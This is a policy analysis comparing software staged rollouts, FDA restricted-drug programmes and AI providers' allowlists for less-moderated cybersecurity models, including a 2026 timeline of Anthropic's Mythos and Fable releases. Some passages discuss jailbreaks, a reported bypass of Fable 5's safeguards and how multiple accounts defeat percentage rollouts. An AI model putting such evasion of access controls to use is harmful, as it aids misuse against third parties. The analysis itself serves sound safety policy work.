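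That policy change, made on 12 June, contained blank fields, which Google's database copied worldwide within seconds. Service Control then crashed in region after region. BTW Media reported that the outage affected more than 50 services and lasted from 10:51 to 18:18 Pacific time, although most regions recovered within two hours. According to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, engineers had built an emergency way to turn off the new checks but hadn't put them behind a feature flag, which would have let them turn the checks on gradually.

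Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two similar failures that year. On 18 November, a database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file its software uses to detect bots. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software could handle 200. According to Cloudflare (2025), the oversized file spread across its network and disrupted websites for about three hours before most traffic recovered.

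Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The system created a new file every five minutes, and the file was faulty only when it came from a part of the database that had already been changed. Websites failed, recovered and failed again, so engineers first suspected an attack.

The second failure came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a newly disclosed software flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updated every server within seconds. They used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, but nobody had used it on that type of rule. Doing so triggered a years-old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

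### Lessons for AI providers

Knight copied its code to a few servers a day, Google worked region by region, and Cloudflare made its database and protection changes gradually. Staging part of the work didn't prevent the failures because the dangerous combination appeared only later or spread through another system. Likewise, an AI provider can run a trial for months and learn nothing about a capability that its first customers never use.

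Knight's loss is a strong argument for retiring old flags. Hodgson describes teams that give flags expiry dates, and some whose software won't start if an expired flag remains. *Feature Flag*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends using a flag to hide unfinished work only when a team can neither release it in small pieces nor leave its visible part until last. AI providers could put expiry dates on allowlist entries too, so that a customer loses access unless someone renews its approval.

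Providers should also roll out configuration changes in stages. An allowlist, a list of countries and a classifier's blocking threshold are all configuration, so a mistake in any of them could loosen moderation for thousands of customers even if the model itself has not changed. Cloudflare has built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and reverses bad changes automatically.

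Speed can still matter. Cloudflare updated its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly, and an AI provider that discovers a new jailbreak has the same reason to hurry. A short test may be a good compromise. Tang and colleagues report that a configuration change at Facebook spent about ten minutes in canary testing and then took about 15 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers.

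The off switch also needs testing. A provider could regularly remove a test account from the allowlist and measure how long the account can still use the less-moderated configuration. Removal might take longer than expected if the service follows Facebook's design, in which a server that can't get new settings keeps using its saved copy. That design keeps the website running, but on an AI service it could leave a suspended customer with access.

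Providers also have to decide what happens when a safeguard breaks. Cloudflare now falls back on the last working bot-detection file, and if there isn't one, it lets the traffic through. That makes sense for Cloudflare, whose customers mainly want their websites to stay online. If an AI provider did the same when a classifier crashed, every customer would briefly have a less-moderated configuration. It would probably be better to block all requests about dangerous subjects until the classifier works again.

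### Where the analogy holds

Targeting works almost the same way for a less-moderated configuration as for a new button. A provider can use the pseudocode above for either, and the rule is equally easy to change.

Comparing groups of customers works well for finding technical faults and false refusals. Suppose a provider randomly gives half of its approved customers a new classifier, which blocks 5% of their requests, while the old one blocks 8% of requests from the other half. With enough customers, the difference probably comes from the classifier, and reviewers can then read a sample of the blocked requests to see which blocks were mistaken.

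A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also quickly shut off access for one customer or for everyone, much as deleting a Nova deployment stops requests to it.

### Where the analogy weakens

If a software bug breaks 20% of requests, it will break about 20% of a random canary's requests on the first day. A canary is a less reliable test for misuse, because a criminal can wait until the provider is watching less closely or look for a way into the early group.

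Percentage rollouts are especially easy to get around by opening multiple accounts. If 10% of accounts are randomly assigned a less-moderated configuration, someone who opens ten accounts has about a 65% chance of getting it on at least one (1 − 0.9^10). With 30 accounts, the chance is about 96%. An allowlist makes this much harder, but its users are selected rather than randomly assigned.

Cloudflare sends changes to one of its main systems to customers on its free plan before paying customers, so that a fault first affects the services it considers least critical. AI providers usually start with their most trusted customers. Both choices limit early harm. However, Cloudflare's free customers run much the same software as everyone else and can reveal the same faults, while approved AI customers are a poor guide to misuse by the public. Random assignment within an allowlist, as in the classifier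 example, doesn't solve this problem.

The two groups can also affect each other. Google warns that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which may go to the ordinary version. Someone could ask a less-moderated model to plan an attack and then ask the standard model to fix the code for it. The provider might count the misuse against the standard model, which would make the less-moderated one look safer than it is.

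LinkedIn's rule of continuing a rollout after seven days without a clear result would be a poor choice for less-moderated models. It suits a company that can detect and reverse most harm quickly. Serious misuse is so rare that, by the rule of three, a test on a small group will usually be inconclusive, so a provider following this rule would nearly always continue. Misuse can also take much longer to discover than a crash, so a one-week canary could miss most of it.

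Releasing to a smaller group doesn't necessarily reduce harm proportionally. Google's calculation that a 5% canary limits failures to 1% of requests works because each failed request does a similar amount of damage. Google notes that the calculation doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks. Limiting a less-moderated configuration to a few customers makes a serious attack less likely, but no less damaging if one of them carries it out.

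Turning off access doesn't recall output that a customer already has. Some ordinary software has this problem too. When Knight stopped its runaway orders, it still had about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. Knight could trade its way out at a loss, but an AI provider has no comparable way to retrieve a working exploit that a customer has already copied.

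## Restricted distribution of medicines

Drug regulators have long dealt with harm that withdrawing a product cannot undo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a dangerous but useful drug on sale by requiring its maker to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). This safety programme can restrict who prescribes, dispenses or receives the drug. Outside researchers and government inspectors have evaluated how well several of these programmes worked and found mixed results.

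### From thalidomide to REMS

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Doctors later found that it helped with a painful complication of leprosy, and in 1998 the FDA approved it for that use with conditions. Its maker, Celgene, had to register every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. Women who could become pregnant had to test negative for pregnancy regularly, and pharmacies could dispense at most four weeks' supply at a time.

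Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, already had a patient registry and compulsory blood tests when thalidomide's programme combined such measures in the form that many restricted drugs now follow. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require such programmes.

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, lists six restrictions the FDA can impose on a drug: certified prescribers, certified pharmacies, supply only in certain settings such as hospitals, evidence that the patient can safely take the drug, continued monitoring, or a patient registry. The FDA can impose them only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. Each restriction must also address a specific serious risk without placing an undue burden on patients. According to *Physician experiences with and perceptions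 of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*, 59 of the 63 REMS programmes running in May 2023 included such restrictions.

An AI provider doesn't have to pass any such test before it restricts a model. But a rejected customer can usually still buy the standard version, while a patient refused a restricted drug may have nothing comparable to take.

### Five steps and their counterparts

Clozapine's programme, which the FDA ended in 2025, worked like this:

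1. The prescriber completed training and became certified.
2. The pharmacy also trained and enrolled. Without enrolling, it couldn't order clozapine from a wholesaler.
3. The prescriber enrolled the patient.
4. The patient had a blood test, and the pharmacist checked the patient's enrolment and result before supplying the drug.
5. The prescriber sent the results to the programme, and the makers reported to the FDA on how well the programme was working.

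Most of these steps have a rough counterpart in restricted access to AI models.

| Part of a REMS | Nearest counterpart for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber certification | Vetting of an organisation or researcher | A REMS also teaches prescribers about the risks |
| Pharmacy certification | Conditions on cloud platforms that resell the model | Providers set these conditions themselves |
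| Patient enrolment | Limits on the number of approved users | Nobody enrols the people whom misuse would harm |
| Test before each supply | A classifier's check of each request | The classifier sees the request but no outside evidence |
| Reporting back | Logs, abuse monitoring and customer feedback | The provider usually keeps the results |
| FDA approval and review | Usually none | The provider writes the rules and judges how well they work |

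The fourth step has the weakest counterpart. For a security firm, the equivalent of a blood test would be for the provider to check, before every job, that the firm has written permission from the owner of each system it plans to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly check authority when a customer applies and rely on the customer to stay within it.

The lack of a regulator like the FDA matters more. The US government's joint review of applications for Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier is the closest equivalent, but it covers only one tier at one company. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to authorities. But a drug maker must report even when nothing has gone wrong, and the standard timetable requires an assessment of the REMS 18 months, three years and seven years after approval. The FDA can fine a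 maker that violates its REMS up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million if the violations continue. No AI provider has a comparable duty to tell an outside body how well its allowlist is working.

### Clozapine's blood tests

Clozapine is probably the most effective drug for schizophrenia. *In Brief* (2025), a note in the independent bulletin The Medical Letter, adds that clozapine reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. In the 1970s its maker withdrew it from several countries after patients in Finland died. The FDA approved it in 1989 for severely ill patients whom other drugs had not helped, and required regular blood tests.

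The rule became known as "no blood, no drug". Honigfeld and colleagues reported in 1998 that, of 99,502 patients in the first five years of the US registry, 382 developed agranulocytosis, the most severe form of the disorder, and 12 died. Based on rates from before the registry, up to 995 cases and 149 deaths would have been expected.

The comparison has no control group. The earlier rates came from far fewer patients, and doctors had since become better at treating the infections. But there is good reason to think testing saved lives, because a patient's blood count often falls before an infection sets in, which gives the doctor time to stop the drug.

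The registry also recorded how many people took clozapine, so researchers could calculate a rate of about 0.38%. By the formula used earlier for misuse, a group of about 780 patients would have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Keeping patients safe this way took up their time. They needed weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the next six, and monthly tests after that. That is about 39 tests in the first year. HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025) reports that the results went into a database that pharmacists could consult. If a result was missing, a patient could lose access to a drug that was working.

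Some patients lost access to clozapine because clinicians misread a healthy result. Black patients have lower neutrophil counts on average, but the normal range came from white populations. In Psychiatric Times' *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine*, a clinician named Weiden said people sometimes mistook a Black patient's normal count for neutropenia and stopped treatment abruptly. These cases resemble AI models' false refusals, except that the person turned away was seriously ill. Weiden considered these mistakes one reason Black patients use clozapine much less.

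### Two programmes the FDA ended in 2025

In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacists and patients to take part in clozapine's programme, and formally removed it on 13 June. The FDA (2025) had asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether clinicians understood it better, and how often they tested patients' blood.

The risk remained, and although it was highest in about the first 18 weeks of treatment, it never fell to zero. But clinicians seemed to understand it much better, and training and guidelines covered it more widely. An advisory committee agreed that doctors should keep testing but concluded that they no longer needed to document the results through the programme. Pharmacy Times (2025) described the committee as nearly unanimous. Patients and carers had told the committee that the programme sometimes kept people from getting clozapine.

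The FDA therefore still advises doctors to order the same tests, but no longer requires pharmacists to see the results before dispensing clozapine. Fewer patients will lose access to the drug because of paperwork, but a doctor who neglects the tests is now less likely to be caught. Nobody can yet be sure which effect will matter more.

Much of the FDA's evidence came from outside the programme. It worked with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the FDA's own Sentinel System, which analyses health records and insurance claims, on studies that together covered 20 years. An outsider evaluating an AI allowlist this way would have few independent records, because the provider or its customers hold most of the relevant data.

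Two weeks later, the FDA removed the programmes for a group of CAR-T cell therapies, which re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack blood cancers. Because these therapies can cause a dangerous immune reaction and damage the nervous system, the programmes had required hospitals to have special certification and immediate access to tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction.

The FDA (2025) decided that cancer specialists now had enough experience and good enough guidelines to manage without the programmes, and noted that reports of the two side effects had remained stable. The specialists had pushed for the change. *Advocacy Alert* (2025), from the transplant and cell therapy society ASTCT, describes a workshop the society held in 2023 with more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others.

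At the same time, the FDA shortened the period patients should stay near a treatment centre. The old requirement was four weeks (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*), and the period on the new labels is at least two. The change should help people in rural areas. Makers still have to follow patients for 15 years to look for later cancers and other long-term harm.

The stable reports came from certified hospitals, so they are weaker evidence of how a hospital that never had to prepare for certification would cope. Similarly, a trial with few reported problems among vetted AI customers is weaker evidence of what would happen with unvetted ones.

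### Fast-acting fentanyl

Clozapine's programme required a test result. The programme for fast-acting fentanyl relied mainly on training and signed promises, and it worked much less well.

These products, which include lozenges and sprays, treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. They can cause people without opioid tolerance to stop breathing. From March 2012, prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol. Prescribers and pharmacists completed training, and patients signed an agreement about the risks.

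In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained under freedom of information law. A year into the strategy, 87.4% of surveyed prescribers knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take the drugs it covered. The manufacturers later analysed insurance claims and found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not opioid-tolerant. A year later, the figure was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

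The surveys may have made prescribers look better informed than they were. Each survey closed at around 300 responses, and over five years only 5.8% of the prescribers contacted responded in time. Those who did may have been the more careful ones. But ignorance explains only part of the problem. In the fourth year, about a third of surveyed prescribers reported giving the drugs to patients with long-term pain that wasn't from cancer. Many said they did so because the drugs worked well or fast, or because other treatments had failed.

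The programme had a plan for punishing prescribers who broke the rules, up to removing them. From the second year on, its checks found no prescription to a patient without opioid tolerance, and it reported removing nobody for inappropriate prescribing. The checks relied on sources such as helpline calls and the programme's database. The claims analysis may have overstated the problem, for example by missing opioids that patients paid for in cash, and the FDA asked the makers to validate it. Even if the analysis was wrong about nine in ten of those 12,916 patients, the checks still missed about 1,300 people.

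The FDA had weakened one of the promises that prescribers had to sign, which originally read "My patient is opioid tolerant". After complaints that this limited prescribers' clinical judgment, the FDA replaced it with a statement that they understood what opioid tolerance means, which a doctor could truthfully sign even if the patient was not tolerant.

### Did the fentanyl programme do any good?

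Rollman and colleagues had no figure from before 2012, so their results can't show whether the programme reduced unsafe prescribing. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*, compared the level and trend of prescribing before and after the programme began. They used 99,601 prescriptions that patients filled between 2010 and 2014 through Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people.

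| Measure | Before the programme | Change when it began | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions per person insured | Falling 1.0% a month | Down 26.7% | Rising 2.0% a month |
| Share of first prescriptions going to patients without known tolerance | About 30% | Down 22.5% | Falling about 2% a month |
| Share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer | Falling slowly | No significant change | No significant change in trend |

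All the changes in the table are relative. A 22.5% fall from 30%, for instance, means about seven percentage points.

So the programme may well have steered the drugs away from the patients most likely to stop breathing. It did little to confine them to people with cancer, who received only 28% of prescriptions over the whole period. Something else could have caused the changes in 2012, but that is less likely because opioid prescribing overall didn't drop when the programme began.

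Total prescribing eventually returned to its old level even though fewer doctors were prescribing, so the remaining doctors must have been writing more prescriptions on average. Similarly, an allowlist of AI customers could shrink without reducing total use of the less-moderated configuration.

The two studies report different shares of patients without tolerance partly because they defined tolerance differently. The manufacturers' analysis required a sufficient daily dose over the seven days just before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if the average dose was high enough over any of five periods, the longest of which was 90 days. An AI provider can also choose how to define misuse, so a published misuse rate is hard to interpret without the definition.

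### The inspector general's reviews

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2013 review covered 49 programmes that the FDA had assessed by the end of 2011. Nineteen had restrictions like those described above, and the FDA had concluded that only one of the 19 was meeting all its goals.

| FDA's conclusion | Programmes with restrictions | All programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting all goals | 1 | 7 |
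| Not meeting all goals | 8 | 21 |
| Unable to tell | 8 | 17 |
| No conclusion recorded | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 49 |

These 18 programmes may still have protected patients. When a programme fell short, it was usually because patients or prescribers didn't know enough about the risks, and a programme can miss an awareness target while still preventing injuries. The eight restricted programmes that the FDA couldn't judge at all are more worrying.

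Missing data was a large part of the problem. Of the 49 reports from drug makers, 23 lacked information that the FDA had requested, and the FDA had no power to punish them for leaving it out. Of the 22 weaknesses the FDA had identified in earlier reports, 19 reappeared in the next ones. The law also required the FDA to evaluate the restrictions on at least one drug every year, but it had completed only one evaluation by the end of 2011.

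HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) found similar problems with two opioid programmes, including the one for fast-acting fentanyl. The FDA kept asking for better data, and took a year to review the makers' fifth annual report. Its analysis suggested that abuse of these fentanyl products, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen since the programme began. The FDA couldn't separate the programme's effect from everything else happening in the opioid crisis. Meanwhile, some opioid makers had undermined the safety messages with deceptive marketing.

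The FDA responded by tightening the programme for fast-acting fentanyl. In 2019 it announced that every outpatient prescription would need documentation of the patient's tolerance and that a registry would track patients, which brought the programme closer to clozapine's. For long-acting opioids, by contrast, it gave up trying to measure whether the programme reduced harm and instead measured how many prescribers took voluntary training.

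Counting trained prescribers is much easier than counting prevented overdoses. An AI provider could similarly fall back on publishing how many customers it had vetted, which would measure its effort but not how much misuse occurred.

### Withholding samples from competitors

A safety restriction can also protect a company's profits. To win approval for a cheaper copy of a drug, a generic maker needs samples of the original to compare with its own version. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler, but a wholesaler can't freely sell a restricted drug. Some brand-name makers also refused to supply samples, citing safety rules.

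Thalidomide was one of the disputed drugs. In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, alleging that Celgene had used the drug's safety programme to keep a competitor off the market. Celgene denied wrongdoing, and the companies later settled.

A brand-name drug maker can also stall when the rules require it to share a safety programme with competitors. AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl* describes a 2016 lawsuit in which dozens of US states accused the maker of Suboxone, an opioid addiction treatment, of failing to take part in such a programme.

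Congress responded with the CREATES Act in December 2019. A generic maker can now sue a brand-name company that won't sell it enough samples on commercially reasonable terms. If the drug is restricted, the generic maker first needs the FDA's authorisation, which deals with the safety objection. A court can order the sale, award legal costs and add a payment large enough to deter such refusals. The Act also made it easier for generic makers to run a separate safety programme when they can't agree on a shared one.

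Security firms that compete with an AI provider have no equivalent right to buy access to its restricted models. A similar law could require the provider to sell to a rival once an independent body confirms that the rival is safe to supply. Such a law would be harder to write for models, because a generic drug maker needs a limited number of samples for a known test, while a security firm wants continuing access for work that nobody can fully specify in advance.

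### Mifepristone

People can also use restrictions to fight over whether a product should be available at all. The FDA has long restricted mifepristone, one of the two drugs in the most common method of abortion in the United States, though it has loosened the rules over time. Louisiana is suing to tighten them, arguing that supply by mail undermines its abortion ban. In July 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for an abortion provider who wanted them loosened, as Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA's Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* reported.

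The dispute was still unresolved in October. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year* that the FDA expected to finish a new safety study in mid-December and report on it by March 2027. The Supreme Court had blocked any change resulting from the Louisiana case until it could consider the case again.

### Side effects and deliberate misuse

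Clozapine and CAR-T are easier to manage than a less-moderated model because their side effects don't change in response to the safety rules. For example, when a patient's white blood cell count falls doesn't depend on how often it is tested. Regulators also know the dose and can count the patients, so last year's rate of harm is a fair guide to next year's. With a model, a person who wants to misuse it can study the checks and change their approach.

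Fentanyl is a better comparison, since the harm depended on what doctors and patients chose to do. It is also a discouraging one, because the FDA had standard doses, enrolled patients, insurance claims and five years of reports, and still struggled to work out what the programme had achieved. But an AI provider that keeps transcripts can read what customers asked for, while a drug maker can't see what happens to a lozenge once the patient takes it home. The provider could also measure misuse of its standard model before launching a less-moderated one, which would give it the baseline that the FDA lacked.

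Medicines and AI models also differ in whom they harm. A patient on clozapine accepts a risk in return for a benefit and can tell a doctor when something goes wrong, whereas the victim of a cyberattack or a fake nude image did not agree to the risk, gets no benefit and may never learn that a model was involved. Medicines can also harm third parties, such as a baby whose mother took thalidomide or a child who finds a fentanyl lozenge. But these victims are usually born to the patient or live with her, so a doctor can warn the patient, who is best placed to protect them.

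Limiting the supply also works better for drugs than for AI models. A thalidomide patient gets four weeks of the drug at a time and has to come back for another check to get more. A customer who has obtained a working exploit from a model can reuse it indefinitely and give it to any number of people before the provider's next check.

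## How restrictions are relaxed and tightened

The FDA kept clozapine's safety programme for more than 35 years. AI providers change their limits much faster. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed who could use its Mythos models, or how, at least eight times.

### Four ways to widen access

The simplest way to relax restrictions is to admit more customers under the same rules. If the new customers resemble the existing ones, what the provider has learned still applies, and the provider can remove any new customer without affecting the rest.

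A provider can also add a region or an inference product. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a set of US data centres for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes GovCloud as the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology. Security teams still have to apply through the Cyber Verification Program, so the new region mainly helps teams that could pass the vetting but had no region where they could use Mythos for ITAR work.

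Lowering the entry requirement is riskier because it admits a different kind of customer, and a clean record among large banks is weak evidence of how one-person security firms will behave.

Finally, a provider can release a version with stronger safeguards to everyone and keep the less-moderated version restricted. This reaches by far the most people, but it relies almost entirely on the safeguards because the provider doesn't vet public users.

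Price can also limit access. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, a 68% cut that could bring in small firms that would have passed the vetting but couldn't pay.

### Mythos from April to November 2026

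Anthropic used all four methods with Mythos in less than eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | No safeguards strong enough for general release |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Protecting critical software before similar models spread |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for vetted users | New safeguards |
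| 12 June | Both models suspended | US government order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 restored for some US organisations | Government approval |
| 1 July | Both models return | Government lifts the controls |
| 21 August | Code scans for Enterprise customers run on Mythos 5 | Users receive only specific outputs |
| 6 October | Three access tiers, open to applications | Tests of the safeguards |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 for everyone, Mythos 5.2 by application | Upgraded model |
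| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud | Demand from government security teams |

The June additions to Project Glasswing brought in more power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. An organisation that needs this protection may still guard its own accounts badly, so Anthropic also made each one meet security requirements before it got access.

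### The general release of Fable 5

Anthropic's public statements about its safeguards changed quickly before the general release. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company had made "swift progress" on safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards. It said it had "yet to develop" them, as had every other developer to its knowledge. On 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5.

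Anthropic may have finished the work that week, or the 2 June statement may have been out of date when it appeared. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company hadn't published a test that the safeguards would have to pass.

Anthropic published test results with the release. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. In another outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

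These tests are more useful for a public release than a clean record among 200 vetted partners would have been, because the public includes people who will attack the safeguards. But Anthropic hadn't announced in advance how many hours of testing it wanted, or whether partial success by a government tester would delay the launch.

Some security executives weren't convinced by the new guardrails. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, told Poireault that by adding them, AI companies were admitting they don't fully trust what their models can do, and that attackers would go after the underlying capability. He had a point, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets more than they would from a weaker model.

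The caution also had drawbacks for legitimate users. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for this kind of model.

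### Suspension and return

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended both models worldwide because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

Mythos 5, the less-moderated model, came back first. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that the Commerce Secretary had cleared it for trusted partners after two weeks of negotiations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the organisations that regained access operate and defend critical infrastructure.

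This order makes more sense if the government cared about who was using each model, not only how much the model refuses. Officials could approve named US organisations for Mythos 5 because it had an allowlist, while Fable 5 had no list of users to approve. An allowlist can therefore let a provider restore part of a service while the rest remains closed.

Both models returned on 1 July, with a tighter safeguard on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

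The 99% figure applies to one technique, and someone who keeps trying may still get through. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic soon applied looser safeguards to a new model, Opus 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 could look for flaws in source code, but could not carry out penetration tests or write exploits. Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive cyber tasks. When a standard model blocks fewer requests, fewer customers need to apply for a less-moderated one.

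### What prompted the later steps

In August Anthropic relied on Claude Security's limited outputs, rather than on vetting, to bring Mythos to Enterprise customers.

In September, customer complaints had more influence. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the release as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. This feedback comes from real use, but it is mostly about false refusals and inconvenience, which legitimate customers are good at reporting.

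The October change lowered the entry requirement for Mythos, so teams no longer had to be responsible for software that millions of people depend on. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) explains that Anthropic combined Glasswing, which had offered Mythos, with the verification programme, which had offered only Opus and Sonnet.

Anthropic attributed its confidence in this step to its CyScenarioBench results. Those results support opening Defense Access, where the safeguards blocked most attacks, but not Red Team Access, where, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the model completed as many tasks as it did without safeguards. That tier's safety depends instead on vetting, account security and monitoring.

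Anthropic also pointed to the programme's benefits. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Only some partners answered its survey, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That is a good reason to give more defenders access, but it isn't evidence about misuse.

By November, both cybersecurity and biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June, the biology programme had been only a plan to give a small number of researchers a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. Relaxing safeguards one subject at a time limits what a thief could do with a stolen account.

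Competition is harder to identify as a cause. In June, Axios noted that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for its less restricted models while Anthropic had no timeline for its own formal programme. Anthropic opened that programme four months later. It may have wanted to avoid losing customers to OpenAI, but the reasons it gave concern safety and defence.

### Azure, DALL·E 2 and Nova

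Microsoft once required every customer to register before using OpenAI's models on Azure. Now it checks only those who want weaker filters or less monitoring. This resembles the split between Fable and Mythos, where anyone can use the guarded version but only customers on an allowlist can use the freer one. The change didn't help customers like Bell's startup, because they couldn't pass the check that remained.

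OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 mainly by admitting more people. In May 2022 it planned to add up to 1,000 users a week. In July it began inviting a million people from its waitlist, and in September it dropped the waitlist. OpenAI said that learning from real use had helped it improve its safety systems. This is closer to the ideal of a staged rollout than most of the Mythos steps. Stability AI had also released the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, about a month before the waitlist ended. OpenAI didn't give that as a reason for ending the waitlist, but the waitlist offered less protection once people could run a similar model on their own computers.

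Amazon's documented limits on the relaxed Nova settings, by contrast, have not changed since launch in October 2025. Amazon doesn't publish how many customers it has admitted, so it may have let in many more since then.

A limit might stay the same for a year because the provider found a problem, because few customers asked for more, or because Amazon's engineers were working on other models. AWS never explained the limits, so outsiders can't tell what would end them.

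### Buying time for defenders

Anthropic argues that restricting Mythos gave defenders time to fix their software before similar models reached attackers. The benefit depends on defenders finding flaws, writing fixes and installing them before then.

In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered cyber defence. They described a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Several of them sell the tools they were urging people to use, but they may still be right that the window is narrow.

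Suppose attackers will have a comparable model nine months after the restricted release, and a flaw takes four months to go from discovery to an installed fix. Only flaws that defenders find in the first five months get fixed in time. If a comparable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, arrives three months early, defenders' lead shrinks by a third, to six months, and the time to find flaws that can still be fixed shrinks by 60%, to two months.

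By the same numbers, an organisation that gains access six months after the first group has only three months left, less than it needs to fix even one flaw. Keeping the allowlist small reduces the risk of a leak, but it also uses up the time the restriction was meant to give organisations to fix flaws.

Some software makers need less than four months. A browser company can send a fix to most users within days, while a power plant may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to install one. Many of the organisations that Anthropic added in June probably face delays more like the power plant's.

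The open-weight objection is that the company restricting a model doesn't control the deadline. Once a capable model's weights are public, people can train away its refusals and run it on their own machines, where no provider can suspend them. Anthropic accepted much of this in June, when it predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That prediction puts the deadline between December 2026 and June 2027.

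Some evidence suggests that part of the gap had already closed. When Anthropic investigated the June report, it found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. But Anthropic considered the work in that report routine, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could match Mythos on harder attacks. Brad Medairy, who leads national cybersecurity at the consulting firm Booz Allen, said in the GovCloud announcement that finding vulnerabilities was still "a clear U.S. advantage". His firm took part in Anthropic's programme and works for the US government, so he isn't neutral.

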